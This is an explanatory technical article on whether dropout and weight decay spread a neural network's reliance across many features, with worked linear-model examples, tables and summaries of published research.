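# How dropout and weight decay affect a neural network's reliance on a few strongly activated features

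## Features, reliance and the two regularisers

Dropout and weight decay are two methods, often used together, that help a neural network perform well on data outside its training set. At each training step, dropout switches off randomly chosen units, and weight decay shrinks the network's weights slightly. Whether they also make the network draw on many features instead of relying on a few strongly activated ones, as textbooks tend to say, depends on the kind of network and on what "relying" means.

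### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result for a given input is the unit's activation.

A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction across several units, responds to, such as a vertical edge in a photograph or praise in a film review. A feature's contribution is the amount it adds to the output, which is its activation times its outgoing weight. A feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and so does a feature with activation 0.1 and weight 20. A weakly activated feature can therefore contribute as much as a strongly activated one, although strong activation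 and large contribution often go together.

A network's reliance on a feature is the change in its output or accuracy when the feature is removed. In a single linear layer, the change in output equals the feature's contribution. In a deep network, later layers may amplify the effect of the removal or compensate for it, so researchers have to measure reliance by ablation, which means setting a unit's activation to zero in the trained network and measuring the effect.

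Training starts from small random weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on the training examples into one number, the training loss, and an optimiser lowers it step by step. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient g, the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises. It then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

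w ← w − η·g

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

A low training loss does not guarantee good predictions on new data, because a network with enough weights can overfit, learning chance patterns in its training set along with the real one. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) induce overfitting by training a linear model with 200 inputs on only 20 examples. The training error falls, while the error on new examples stays the same. Regularisation is any change to training meant to close this gap, though it usually raises the training loss somewhat.

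### Dropout

At each training step dropout draws a random mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit. With dropout rate q, a unit whose activation is h passes on

h′ = 0 with probability q
h′ = h/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q

Dropout divides each surviving activation h by 1 − q, where q is the probability of dropping it. This keeps the average at h, since (1 − q) · h/(1 − q) = h. At q = 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes either 0 or 6. Dive into Deep Learning's *Dropout* chapter notes that a dropped unit's gradient is also zero, so that example contributes nothing to the update of the unit's weights. After training, the full network makes predictions without masks or rescaling.

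Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in a slightly different form in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 during training, left the surviving activations alone, and halved the outgoing weights after training. They called the result the "mean network" because dropout can also be seen as an efficient way to train a huge number of networks that share their weights. For a network with one hidden layer of N units and a softmax output (which turns scores into probabilities), the mean network gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2^N possible thinned networks. In deeper networks it is an approximation, though Hinton and colleagues found that it performs much like the average of many dropout networks.

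### Weight decay

The usual route to weight decay is the L2 penalty. It adds the squared weights to the training loss L:

L + (λ/2) · (sum of all w²)

The coefficient λ sets the strength. The gradient of the penalty for a weight w is λw, so an SGD step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·g

Weight decay multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one at every step, before the gradient from the data is applied. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a weight loses a thousandth of its size per step, and without any gradient from the data it would halve in about 700 steps. A weight keeps its size only if the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay, and it settles where that gradient equals −λw. In the overfitting example above, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 3. The training error rose, the error on new examples fell, and half the sum of squared weights shrank from 0.0096 to 0.0014.

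Under SGD it makes no difference whether one adds the penalty to the loss or shrinks the weights directly. Under Adam, an optimiser in wide use for large networks, it does. Adam gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradients and a running average v of their squares, corrects both for the first few steps, and updates

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the loss contains an L2 penalty, the term λw enters the gradient and Adam divides it by √v like everything else. Take two weights that both equal 1, one with gradients of typical size 10 and the other with gradients of typical size 0.1. For small λ, the penalty shrinks the weight with large gradients by about ηλ/10 per step and the weight with small gradients by about 10ηλ, a hundred times as much.

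Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that this mismatch has no fix within the L2 form. For an optimiser that rescales different weights' gradients differently, no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces plain shrinkage. Their remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the gradient and applies it separately:

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Now all weights shrink at the same relative rate. The form shown here comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026); Loshchilov and Hutter's version leaves η out of the last term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for training language models. On image classification tasks, AdamW cut the test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty.

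Under Adam, an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay (AdamW) affect strongly activated features differently. The gradient for a unit's outgoing weight is the unit's activation times an error signal from the layer above. Strongly activated units therefore tend to have outgoing weights with large gradients, and an L2 penalty under Adam shrinks these weights least. AdamW instead decays all weights by the same proportion, whatever their gradients. Software libraries long offered the L2 penalty under the name "weight decay", so two experiments that both report weight decay with Adam may have regularised the strongest features quite differently.

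### Sparse activations and concentrated reliance

Activation sparsity means that few units are active for any one input. It is easily confused with concentrated reliance, which means that most of the output depends on a few features, so the prediction fails without them.

A network might have 1,000 units that recognise 100 kinds of animal, with ten units for each kind. A picture of a heron would activate ten units and leave 990 at zero, which is very sparse. Yet deleting ten units at random would leave almost every animal with most of its ten, and deleting all the heron units would affect only the recognition of herons.

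Suppose a credit-scoring network has 1,000 units, all with activation 1 for every applicant. Three of them have outgoing weights of 10, and the other 997 have weights of 0.001. The activations are not sparse at all, but the three units supply 30 of the total output of 30.997, so deleting them removes 97% of every applicant's score. Counting active units would not reveal this reliance on three of them.

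A single number helps to compare such cases. For positive contributions c₁ to cₙ, the effective number of features is

(c₁ + … + cₙ)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

The formula gives n if n features contribute equally, so it gives 1 if one feature contributes everything. Doubling every contribution doesn't change the result. For the credit network the result is 3.2, out of a thousand active units. For the animal network it is 10 for any single picture, but 1,000 if one first averages the contributions over the same number of pictures of each animal, so it matters whether a figure describes one input or a whole dataset.

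The formula needs the restriction to positive contributions. The *Weight Decay* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, in the current online edition, gives an example with two nearly identical thermometers and two linear models that read them. One model has weights 1 and 1, the other 501 and −499. When both thermometers show 20 degrees, both models output 40. But the second model's contributions are 10,020 and −9,980, for which the formula returns a meaningless count of about 0.000008 features. Large contributions that cancel need a different description, and dropout's inventors used the term co-adaptation, which the last part of this section covers.

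### Why training favours the strongest features

Even without a regulariser, gradient descent gives larger weights to more strongly activated features. For example, a linear classifier might have two features that both separate two classes perfectly. One has activation 3 in class A and −3 in class B, and the other has activation 1 in class A and −1 in class B. Both weights start at zero. On each training example, the gradient for a weight is its feature's activation times a shared error factor, so the weights grow in the ratio 3 to 1 and the contributions in the ratio 9 to 1. The effective number of features is 1.2. The weaker feature contributes only a tenth of the output, although it is just as reliable.

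The gradient for each feature also depends on the shared error factor. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output in favour of the correct class. The error factor is the size of this loss's slope, 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once a strong feature has pushed the output to 5 by itself, little error remains, and every other feature receives about one seventy-fifth of the gradient it would have received at the start.

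The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where the favoured feature is the more common one instead of the stronger one. One feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only a fraction of them. Neither occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. A network trained on such data still fails to classify an example with high confidence when only the rarer feature is present.

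*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights. The loss it analyses includes an L2 penalty on the weights, so the theorem shows that starvation can occur even with weight decay.

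Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clouds of points in the plane. When the clouds overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. After a small shift made a straight boundary sufficient, the network nearly ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary. This toy problem has only two input dimensions and cannot settle what happens in large networks, but here both regularisers left the network relying almost entirely on one axis.

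Penalising the network's squared outputs instead of its squared weights did help. Pezeshki and colleagues call this spectral decoupling. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network had relied on colour. Spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network with the output penalty still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes. The comparison somewhat favours spectral decoupling because the researchers tuned its settings on the test environment, as they did for the competing methods.

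Gradient starvation helps when the strongest features also predict well on new data, because ignoring the weaker ones keeps the network from fitting noise. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large networks overfit less than expected for their size. Starvation does harm when the strongest feature is an accident of the training set, like the colour of the digits.

### The claim and where it came from

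In the standard account of weight decay, given by Zhang and colleagues, the L2 penalty falls hardest on large weights and so favours models that "distribute weight evenly across a larger number of features". They write that the L1 penalty, which adds up absolute weights instead of squares, sets many weights to zero and concentrates the rest on a small set of features, which makes it useful for selecting features. Vasilev, Slater and colleagues (2019), in *Python Deep Learning*, apply the L2 claim to neural networks without qualification, writing that weight decay keeps a network from relying too heavily on a few features. The course notes *Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* make much the same claim about a network's inputs.

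The textbooks themselves contain reasons for caution. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, the true rule gives all 200 inputs the same weight, 0.01, so the data already favour an even spread, and the example cannot show what weight decay does when a few inputs matter more than the rest. The current online edition instead describes the L2 penalty as a filter that leaves directions in which the data vary a lot nearly untouched and damps those in which they vary little. It adds that the reasoning about the size of the weights applies directly only to linear models. Equal weights also do not guarantee equal contributions. If two features have activations of 3 and 1, equal weights still yield contributions in the ratio 3 to 1, and an effective number of 1.6.

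Dropout is likewise said to keep the output from depending too much on any one unit, because that unit may be missing at the next step. Fleuret, in the lecture slides *Dropout*, describes it as a method that "distributes the representation". Hinton and colleagues originally had the narrower aim of preventing co-adaptation, where a feature detector helps only when several other specific detectors are present. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, explained that co-adaptation arises because the gradient updates each unit given what all the others are doing. Units therefore come to fix one another's mistakes, and the arrangement fails on new data. If any other unit may be dropped, each unit has to be useful by itself. Hinton and colleagues compared the extreme case to naive Bayes, a classifier that trains every feature separately to predict the class.

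Co-adaptation and concentrated reliance can each occur without the other. The thermometer model with weights 501 and −499 is highly co-adapted, since either weight is useless alone, yet it relies on both inputs about equally. A network whose output comes from a single unit has no co-adaptation at that level, but its reliance is as concentrated as possible. So evidence that dropout reduces co-adaptation would not by itself show that it spreads reliance.

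The early evidence was indirect. Hinton and colleagues reported that the best published result for a standard network on MNIST, a benchmark of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, was 160 errors, and that dropout together with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130. These error counts measure accuracy on new data. To show the effect on features, they displayed a random sample of first-layer detectors, which looked like simple pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it. They did not remove units from the trained networks in that experiment to see how much the output depended on them.

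If dropout and weight decay spread a network's reliance over more features, as is commonly claimed, networks trained with them should lose less performance when an experimenter deletes their few strongest features. The following sections test this prediction, beginning with linear models, where the answer follows from algebra.

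## How each penalty divides a prediction among features in a linear model

In a linear model, the output is the sum of the features' contributions. Take a model with four features whose activations on one training example are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The target is 1, and the loss is the squared error:

f = 3w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄
loss = (1 − f)²

The features are redundant because each could reach the target alone, the strong one with a weight of 1/3 and a weak one with a weight of 1. Infinitely many other combinations of weights also bring the loss to zero, so the regulariser determines how the model divides the output among the four features. The same applies to the last layer of a deep network. Helmbold and Long (2015) point out in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that an analysis of dropout in linear classifiers also describes a deep network's output units.

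### The same output from three regularisers

The strengths below are such that L1, L2 and dropout all end with an output of 0.8, which leaves only the division to compare.

The L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of squared weights, here with λ = 3. (The previous section had a factor of ½ in the penalty. It goes with a ½ in front of the squared error, and leaving out both does not change the solution.) At the minimum, the derivative for each weight is zero:

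−2xⱼ(1 − f) + 2λwⱼ = 0, so wⱼ = xⱼ(1 − f)/λ

Multiplying both sides by xⱼ and summing over the four features gives f = 12(1 − f)/λ, because 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. With λ = 3 this is f = 4(1 − f), so f = 0.8. The strong feature has a weight of 0.2 and contributes 0.6 to the prediction, while each weak feature has a weight of 0.067 and contributes 0.067.

The L1 penalty adds 1.2 times the sum of absolute weights. At the minimum, any positive weight must satisfy 2xⱼ(1 − f) = 1.2. For the strong feature, this requires the error 1 − f to be 0.2. At that error, the left-hand side is only 0.4 for a weak feature, so raising its weight would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss. The weak weights therefore stay at zero, and the strong feature contributes the entire prediction of 0.8.

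Dropout has no explicit penalty, but averaging over its random masks produces one. Let mⱼ be the random multiplier, 0 or 1/(1 − q), that dropout applies to the contribution cⱼ. The average squared error of a random output equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Each mⱼ averages 1, so the mean output is f. The average of mⱼ² is (1 − q) · 1/(1 − q)² = 1/(1 − q), so the variance of mⱼ is 1/(1 − q) − 1 = q/(1 − q). Since dropout draws each multiplier independently, the variances of the terms add up, and the average loss is

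(1 − f)² + q/(1 − q) · (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²)

*Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) derives this as one case of a general formula for training on randomly corrupted inputs. With q = 0.5, the factor q/(1 − q) is 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each contribution to zero gives cⱼ = 1 − f for all four features, whatever their activations. The contributions sum to f, so f = 4(1 − f). The output is again 0.8, and each feature contributes 0.2.

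| Regulariser | Weights | Contributions | Effective number of features | Output without the strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, strength 1.2 | 0.267, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2, λ = 3 | 0.2, 0.067, 0.067, 0.067 | 0.6, 0.067, 0.067, 0.067 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Dropout, q = 0.5 | 0.067, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 0.6 |

In this example, dropout spreads the prediction across the features, as described in textbooks. Removing any one feature, including the strong one, lowers the output by a quarter. With L2, removing the strong feature lowers the output by three quarters, which is closer to L1's result than to dropout's.

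Under dropout, the average squared error in this example is higher when the weights are more concentrated. With the L1 weights and q = 0.5, the output during training would be either 0 or 1.6 with equal probability, and the average squared error would be 0.68. The error would be 0.41 with the L2 weights and is 0.20 with the even split.

### Why L2 leaves most of the output with the strongest feature

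L2 adds up squared weights and dropout adds up squared contributions. Since w = c/x, a contribution c from a feature with activation x costs

- |c|/x under L1
- c²/x² under L2
- c² under dropout

up to a constant factor. Under dropout the activation has dropped out of the formula, and the cheapest way to reach a given total is to divide it equally. Under L1 each unit of output costs a third as much from the strong feature as from a weak one, so the cheapest way is to take everything from the strong feature. Under L2 the cost rises with the square of the contribution, which makes it worthwhile to use all four, but the strong feature's contribution costs only a ninth as much as an equal contribution from a weak one.

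The L2 solution produces an output of 0.8 with a sum of squared weights of 0.053. The sum would be 0.071 if the strong feature supplied the whole output, and 0.124 if all the features contributed equally. L2 therefore penalizes an even split more than complete reliance on the strong feature.

In general, L2 gives a feature this share of the output:

share of feature j = xⱼ²/(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²)

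The strong feature's share here is 9/12, or 75%. It would be 25% if the feature's activation were 1, like the others', 57% at an activation of 2, and 97% at 10. The share does not depend on the strength λ, so stronger decay shrinks the total without making the division more even. The dropout rate also affects only the total, which is 4/(4 + q/(1 − q)), and dropout divides that total evenly among the features.

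Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that L2 distributes weight evenly across many features when those features are redundant and equally strong. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) notes that rescaling every feature to the same overall size is standard practice before penalised regression and the default in glmnet, a widely used software package. If one rescales the four activations to 1, 1, 1, 1 and sets λ = 1, L2 also gives 0.2 each. The units in a neural network's hidden layers are not guaranteed to be equally strong, and a few may be much more active than the rest.

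A penalty that targets concentration directly would have to depend on the features' shares. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) proposes one for decision trees trained by gradient descent, to make a few features dominate each decision. It normalises the absolute weights at each node and then rewards departures from equal shares. Like the effective number of features, this measure stays the same if all weights double, whereas the L1 and L2 penalties increase. But a feature's share of the weight can differ from its share of the output. In the dropout solution above, the strong feature has 10% of the total weight and supplies 25% of the output.

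### What gradient descent does without a penalty

The 9 to 1 ratio under L2 is also what gradient descent produces by itself. For squared error, each step without a penalty is

w ← w + 2η(1 − f)·x

Each training step adds a multiple of the activation vector (3, 1, 1, 1) to the weights. If the weights start at zero, the strong feature's weight therefore stays three times as large as each weak one's, as in the two-feature classifier in the previous section. Training without a penalty ends with an output of 1, of which the strong feature supplies 0.75 and each weak one 0.083. Weight decay with λ = 3 multiplies all four contributions by 0.8, so the shares, the effective number of 1.7 and the percentage lost by deleting the strong feature stay the same.

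Decay makes more difference when the weights do not start at zero. Suppose they start at (0, 1, −1, 0). The second and third features then contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. The gradient never changes this cancelling part of the weights, because it has no effect on the output. Without decay, training ends with contributions of 0.75, 1.083, −0.917 and 0.083. They add up to 1, but if the second feature disappears, the output falls to −0.083. Weight decay with λ = 3 and a learning rate of 0.01 shrinks the cancelling part towards zero, multiplying it by 0.94 at every step and halving it in about 11 steps.

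Dropout removes the leftover in a different way. Whenever the mask deletes the second feature and keeps the third, the two no longer cancel, the error rises, and the gradient corrects the weights. Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, prove a general version of this for linear regression with a small enough constant learning rate. If two training runs use the same masks but start from different weights, their weights converge to each other exponentially fast, even when the features are so redundant that ordinary gradient descent would preserve the difference forever. The weights keep fluctuating as the masks change, but their long-run distribution does not depend on the starting weights.

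In this one-example model, decay spreads reliance only by removing large contributions left over from the start. A network with several layers of weights behaves differently, as a later section explains.

### Many examples

A training set with many examples also has many directions in which the features vary, and L2 does not shrink them all alike. A direction here is a weighted combination of features, for example the sum or the difference of two thermometer readings. Let s² be the sum of the squared values that this combination takes over the training set, with the combination's weights scaled to length one. Statisticians call linear regression with an L2 penalty ridge regression, and Hastie (2020) shows in *Ridge Regularization* that it multiplies the part of the ordinary least-squares solution along each such direction by

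s²/(s² + λ)

The formula applies along the natural axes of the data, which are called principal components if each feature averages zero. In the four-feature example, the data vary only along (3, 1, 1, 1), where s² = 12, so the formula gives 12/(12 + 3) = 0.8.

The two nearly identical thermometers from the previous section show how this affects redundant features of equal strength. Suppose noise in the target has pushed the least-squares weights to 501 and −499, which is a weight of 1 on each thermometer plus 500 times their difference. The readings rise and fall together, so s² might be 10,000 for the sum but only 0.001 for the difference. With λ = 1, ridge regression keeps 99.99% of the weight on the sum and 0.1% of the weight on the difference, so the thermometers' weights become about 1.5 and 0.5. More generally, ridge regression brings the weights of correlated features closer together,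 and Hastie notes that identical features get identical weights. This is again because the penalty squares each weight. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two identical features adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the penalty, half as much as putting it all on one feature.

L1 has no such preference, since weights of 0.5 and 0.5 incur the same penalty as weights of 1 and 0. Small variations in the data then determine which feature gets the weight. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) analyses two noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity, together with a third feature included directly in the data. As the L1 penalty decreases, one of the two measurements enters the model first, and with high probability the third feature enters before the other measurement. Which measurement enters first can change with the sample. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that the lasso (linear regression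 with an L1 penalty) is unstable, meaning there is no useful guarantee that a small change to the training data will have a small effect on the model's errors. L2 has such a guarantee, which tightens in proportion to the number of training examples.

When features carry different information, an L2 penalty can make a linear model's reliance more concentrated than it would be with no penalty. Suppose two uncorrelated features have s² = 9 and s² = 1, and both have a least-squares weight of 1. Over the whole dataset, their contributions have sizes 3 and 1, and the effective number of features is 1.6. With λ = 3, ridge regression multiplies the strong feature's weight by 9/12 and the weak one's by 1/4. The contributions shrink to 2.25 and 0.25, and the effective number falls to 1.2.

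When features are uncorrelated, dropout neither spreads reliance nor concentrates it. Li and colleagues show that dropout then gives the ordinary least-squares weights before the usual rescaling for prediction, which multiplies every weight by 1 − q, where q is the dropout rate. At q = 0.5 the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, and the effective number is still 1.6. Neither feature can replace the other when it is missing, so the best response to random deletion is to shrink both weights. Dropout evens out contributions only among features that carry overlapping information about the target.

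### Dropout as L2 on rescaled features

The dropout penalty for many examples follows from adding up the squared contributions over the training set. For linear regression it is

q/(1 − q) · (sum over features of sⱼ²·wⱼ²)

where sⱼ² is now the sum of feature j's squared activations. Hastie describes this as a generalised form of ridge regression, with a separate penalty strength for every feature. It is the same as first dividing each feature by its overall size sⱼ and then applying an ordinary L2 penalty of strength q/(1 − q). If all features already have the same size, the two methods give identical solutions. If they do not, dropout regularises the weights of larger features more heavily than ridge regression does, as *Bayesian Dropout* (2015) also observes. In word counts, for instance, a very common word has a much larger sⱼ than a rare one, so dropout holds its weight down more.

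For linear regression with equally sized features, then, dropout offers nothing beyond L2. Wager and colleagues found that this changes with logistic regression, the linear model for classification with two classes. It converts the output into a probability p for one class and trains on the cross-entropy loss. There the dropout penalty is approximately

½ · q/(1 − q) · (sum over examples of p(1 − p) · sum of squared contributions on that example)

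The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The same contributions therefore add about 25 times less to the dropout penalty when the prediction is that confident. A feature also adds nothing to this penalty on examples where its activation is zero. Suppose the word "masterpiece" occurs in 4 of 100 film reviews, nearly always positive ones. The L2 penalty on a weight of 2 is the same for this word as for a word that occurs in every review. Under dropout, only the four reviews that contain "masterpiece" add to the penalty for its weight, and they add little if the model's predictions for them are confident.

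Wager and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulation with 75 training examples. Only 50 rare features carried information about the class. They were active in groups of ten, each group in 4% of the examples. Another 1,000 features were always active and carried no information. All features had the same expected size, so the comparison separates the effect of the logistic loss from that of rescaling. On test examples with some informative feature active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and L2 66%, averaged over 100 runs and with both methods tuned. Over all test examples, most of which contained no information, dropout reached 55% and L2 53%. On six real text classification tasks, dropout beat L2 by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

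Despite this gain, a model that gives high weights to many rare words may still classify a particular review by two or three of them. Wager and colleagues add in a footnote that dropout helps rare, informative features only when they occur together with others that indicate the same class, since the model can then be confident whenever they appear. This dependence on co-occurring features is a mild form of the co-adaptation that dropout is supposed to prevent.

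The formula for logistic regression is an approximation that assumes the masks add only modest noise. On a text task with 22,000 features, it stayed close to the exact penalty for most of training and diverged only as the model became very confident. Helmbold and Long warn that the noise can be too large for the approximation to hold. They also show by exact analysis that dropout can even allow the weight on a single feature to grow without limit, as the next section discusses.

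### When an even spread helps prediction

Whether a model should spread its output across several features depends on the errors those features make on new data. Averaging helps when the features measure the same thing with independent errors. If four such thermometers are each typically off by 1 degree, their average is typically off by 0.5 degrees. L2 and dropout both lead to this average if the thermometers' readings are equally strong.

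When the features have unequal strengths, the best division depends on whether the error in an activation grows with its size. If each of the four activations in the example fluctuates independently by 10% of its own size, the output fluctuates by 0.08 with the L1 weights, 0.061 with the L2 weights and 0.04 with the dropout weights. But if each fluctuates by 0.1 regardless of its size, the strong feature has the smallest relative error. The dropout weights, which divide the prediction evenly, then give the largest output fluctuation, 0.035, compared with 0.027 for the L1 weights and 0.023 for the L2 weights.

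Van der Maaten and colleagues show that, for squared error, training on inputs with random noise of a fixed size is equivalent to ridge regression (L2), whatever the exact distribution of the noise, as long as it averages zero. Dropout noise is instead proportional to the activation. This gives users a reason to choose dropout if they expect sensors to fail completely, and L2 if they expect all sensors to be slightly inaccurate.

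Van der Maaten and colleagues tested the case of complete failure on MNIST, the handwritten digits from the previous section. They trained linear classifiers on the 784 pixels and set random pixels in the test images to zero. When half of the pixels were missing, training with dropout noise improved performance by 40%, 47% and 60% for three losses, compared with the usual penalties. They attribute the improvement to redundancy, because dropout encourages a non-zero weight on every useful pixel in case it is the one that survives, which counteracts gradient starvation.

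The test favours dropout because the deletions were of the same kind as those in training, the researchers tuned all methods separately for each share of missing pixels, and the test deleted pixels at random. Dropout did better than FDROP, a method designed for the worst possible deletions, but the experiment does not show which would do better if someone deliberately removed the most important pixels.

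### When it hurts

Spreading a prediction across features does harm when some of them are irrelevant and fit the training data only by chance. Suppose the three weak features in the example equalled 1 by chance, and on new data each is randomly 1 or −1, while the strong feature is still 3 and the target still 1. The L1 model still outputs 0.8, so its squared error is 0.04. The average squared error is 0.17 for the L2 model and 0.76 for the dropout model, because three quarters of the dropout model's output on the training example came from the irrelevant features.

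The ranking reverses if the strong feature is the accidental one, taking the value 3 or −3 at random on new data while the weak features remain reliable. The average squared error is then 1.64 for the L1 model, 1.0 for the L2 model and 0.20 for the dropout model. A model that always outputs 0 would also have an error of 1.0, so L2's partial spread gives no improvement over that baseline. None of the three methods can distinguish the two cases from the single training example.

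The penalties differ in how much training data they need to learn which features matter. Ng proves in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to learn well grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With an L2 penalty, it grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features in the worst case, as *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports from the same work. Going from 100 irrelevant features to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the number of features by 100.

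The L2 result holds for every rotationally invariant method, meaning one whose predictions stay the same when one replaces the features with rotated mixtures of them. Rotation does not change the sum of squared weights, so L2 does not favor a solution that uses three of the original features over one that uses three arbitrary mixtures of all of them. L2 therefore cannot exploit the fact that only a few of the original features matter.

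Dropout acts on each feature separately, so it is not rotationally invariant, and it can do well on data with many irrelevant features. On reviews of Amazon products, with 20,000 words as features and about 2,000 training examples per product type, van der Maaten and colleagues got the best results with dropout rates of 0.8 or 0.9 and cut the test error by up to 22%. The error rose steeply at rates above 0.9. The researchers suggest that few of the words express any sentiment, and that heavy dropout protects the classifier against the others.

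## What dropout does in classifiers and deep networks

With squared error, dropout adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared feature contributions. The penalty grows without limit as any one contribution grows, and for a given total contribution it is smallest when redundant features contribute equally. Neither property fully holds for a classifier trained on cross-entropy loss, and hidden layers complicate the analysis further.

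### The cost of one large weight

Take a linear classifier with two classes, in which a single feature contributes c to the output in favour of the correct class. With probability q dropout deletes the feature, which leaves an output of 0 and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Otherwise it rescales the contribution to c/(1 − q). The average loss is

q · ln 2 + (1 − q) · ln(1 + e^(−c/(1 − q)))

As c grows, the second term goes to zero, and so does the loss of the full model, ln(1 + e^(−c)). The penalty, which is the average loss under dropout minus the loss of the full model, therefore levels off at q · ln 2. At q = 0.5, it is 0.097 for a contribution of 1 and 0.347 for contributions of both 10 and 1,000.

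Helmbold and Long prove that this limit on the dropout penalty holds for any distribution of inputs. The limit is proportional to the fraction of examples in which the feature is active. For the word "masterpiece", which occurred in 4 of 100 film reviews, the penalty at q = 0.5 can never exceed 0.014. The size of the activation does not affect the limit. L1 and L2 penalties on the same weight, by contrast, keep rising as the weight grows.

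The approximate formula for logistic regression in the previous section does not capture this effect. For a contribution of 10, it gives a penalty of 0.002, which is about 150 times too small. The formula assumes that dropout's noise is small, but here the noise moves the output between 0 and 20.

Dropout's penalty is bounded, so it cannot by itself stop a weight from growing. Growth stops only if the feature points to the wrong class in some examples, where a larger weight raises the ordinary loss. Without such examples, a larger weight always lowers the average loss, and training under dropout has no best solution. Helmbold and Long show that a unique best solution exists exactly when every feature sometimes points to the wrong class. By contrast, an L2 penalty always gives a finite solution.

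Dropout can penalize two large weights much more than one. Suppose one feature contributes 10 and another −5, so the full output is 5. At q = 0.5, four outcomes are equally likely: 10 with both features present, 20 with only the first, −10 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The −10 output has a loss of 10, and the penalty is 2.67. If both contributions double, the penalty rises to 5.17, and it keeps rising in proportion to their size.

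A model with all weights at zero has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.693) and no penalty, so training would never settle on a model whose penalty is above 0.693. This rules out the two conflicting features at this size, but not a single feature with a contribution of 1,000. Helmbold and Long conclude from this contrast that dropout favours classifiers with a very large weight on a single feature, and more strongly than L1 does, since L1 penalises one weight of 10 and two weights of 5 equally.

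### Features that agree

This seems to contradict the textbook claim that dropout spreads reliance. The conflict disappears once one asks whether the features agree. Suppose n features all point to the correct class in every example, and all have large weights. The classifier then has almost no loss unless dropout deletes all n features at once, which happens with probability q^n. The average loss is

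q^n · ln 2

At q = 0.5, this limit is 0.347 for one feature, 0.173 for two and 0.043 for four. A classifier with four reliable features therefore has one-eighth the loss of a classifier with one, so dropout favors using the additional features. Helmbold and Long derive the same limit in an appendix.

The dropout penalty can fall as a weight rises from zero, whereas an L1 or L2 penalty always increases. If one feature contributes 4 and a second contributes nothing, the dropout penalty at q = 0.5 is 0.33. Raising the second feature's contribution to 1 lowers the penalty to 0.20, because the classifier can still use that feature when the mask deletes the stronger one. Helmbold and Long write that dropout here pushes up the smaller weights to "share the prediction responsibility".

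However, the sharing doesn't have to be equal. The table compares several ways to produce an output from features that all agree, at q = 0.5.

| Contributions | Effective number of features | Average loss under dropout | Output without the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.347 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 0.071 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.048 | 6 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10 | 2.3 | 0.043 | 30 |
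| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4 | 0.043 | 60 |

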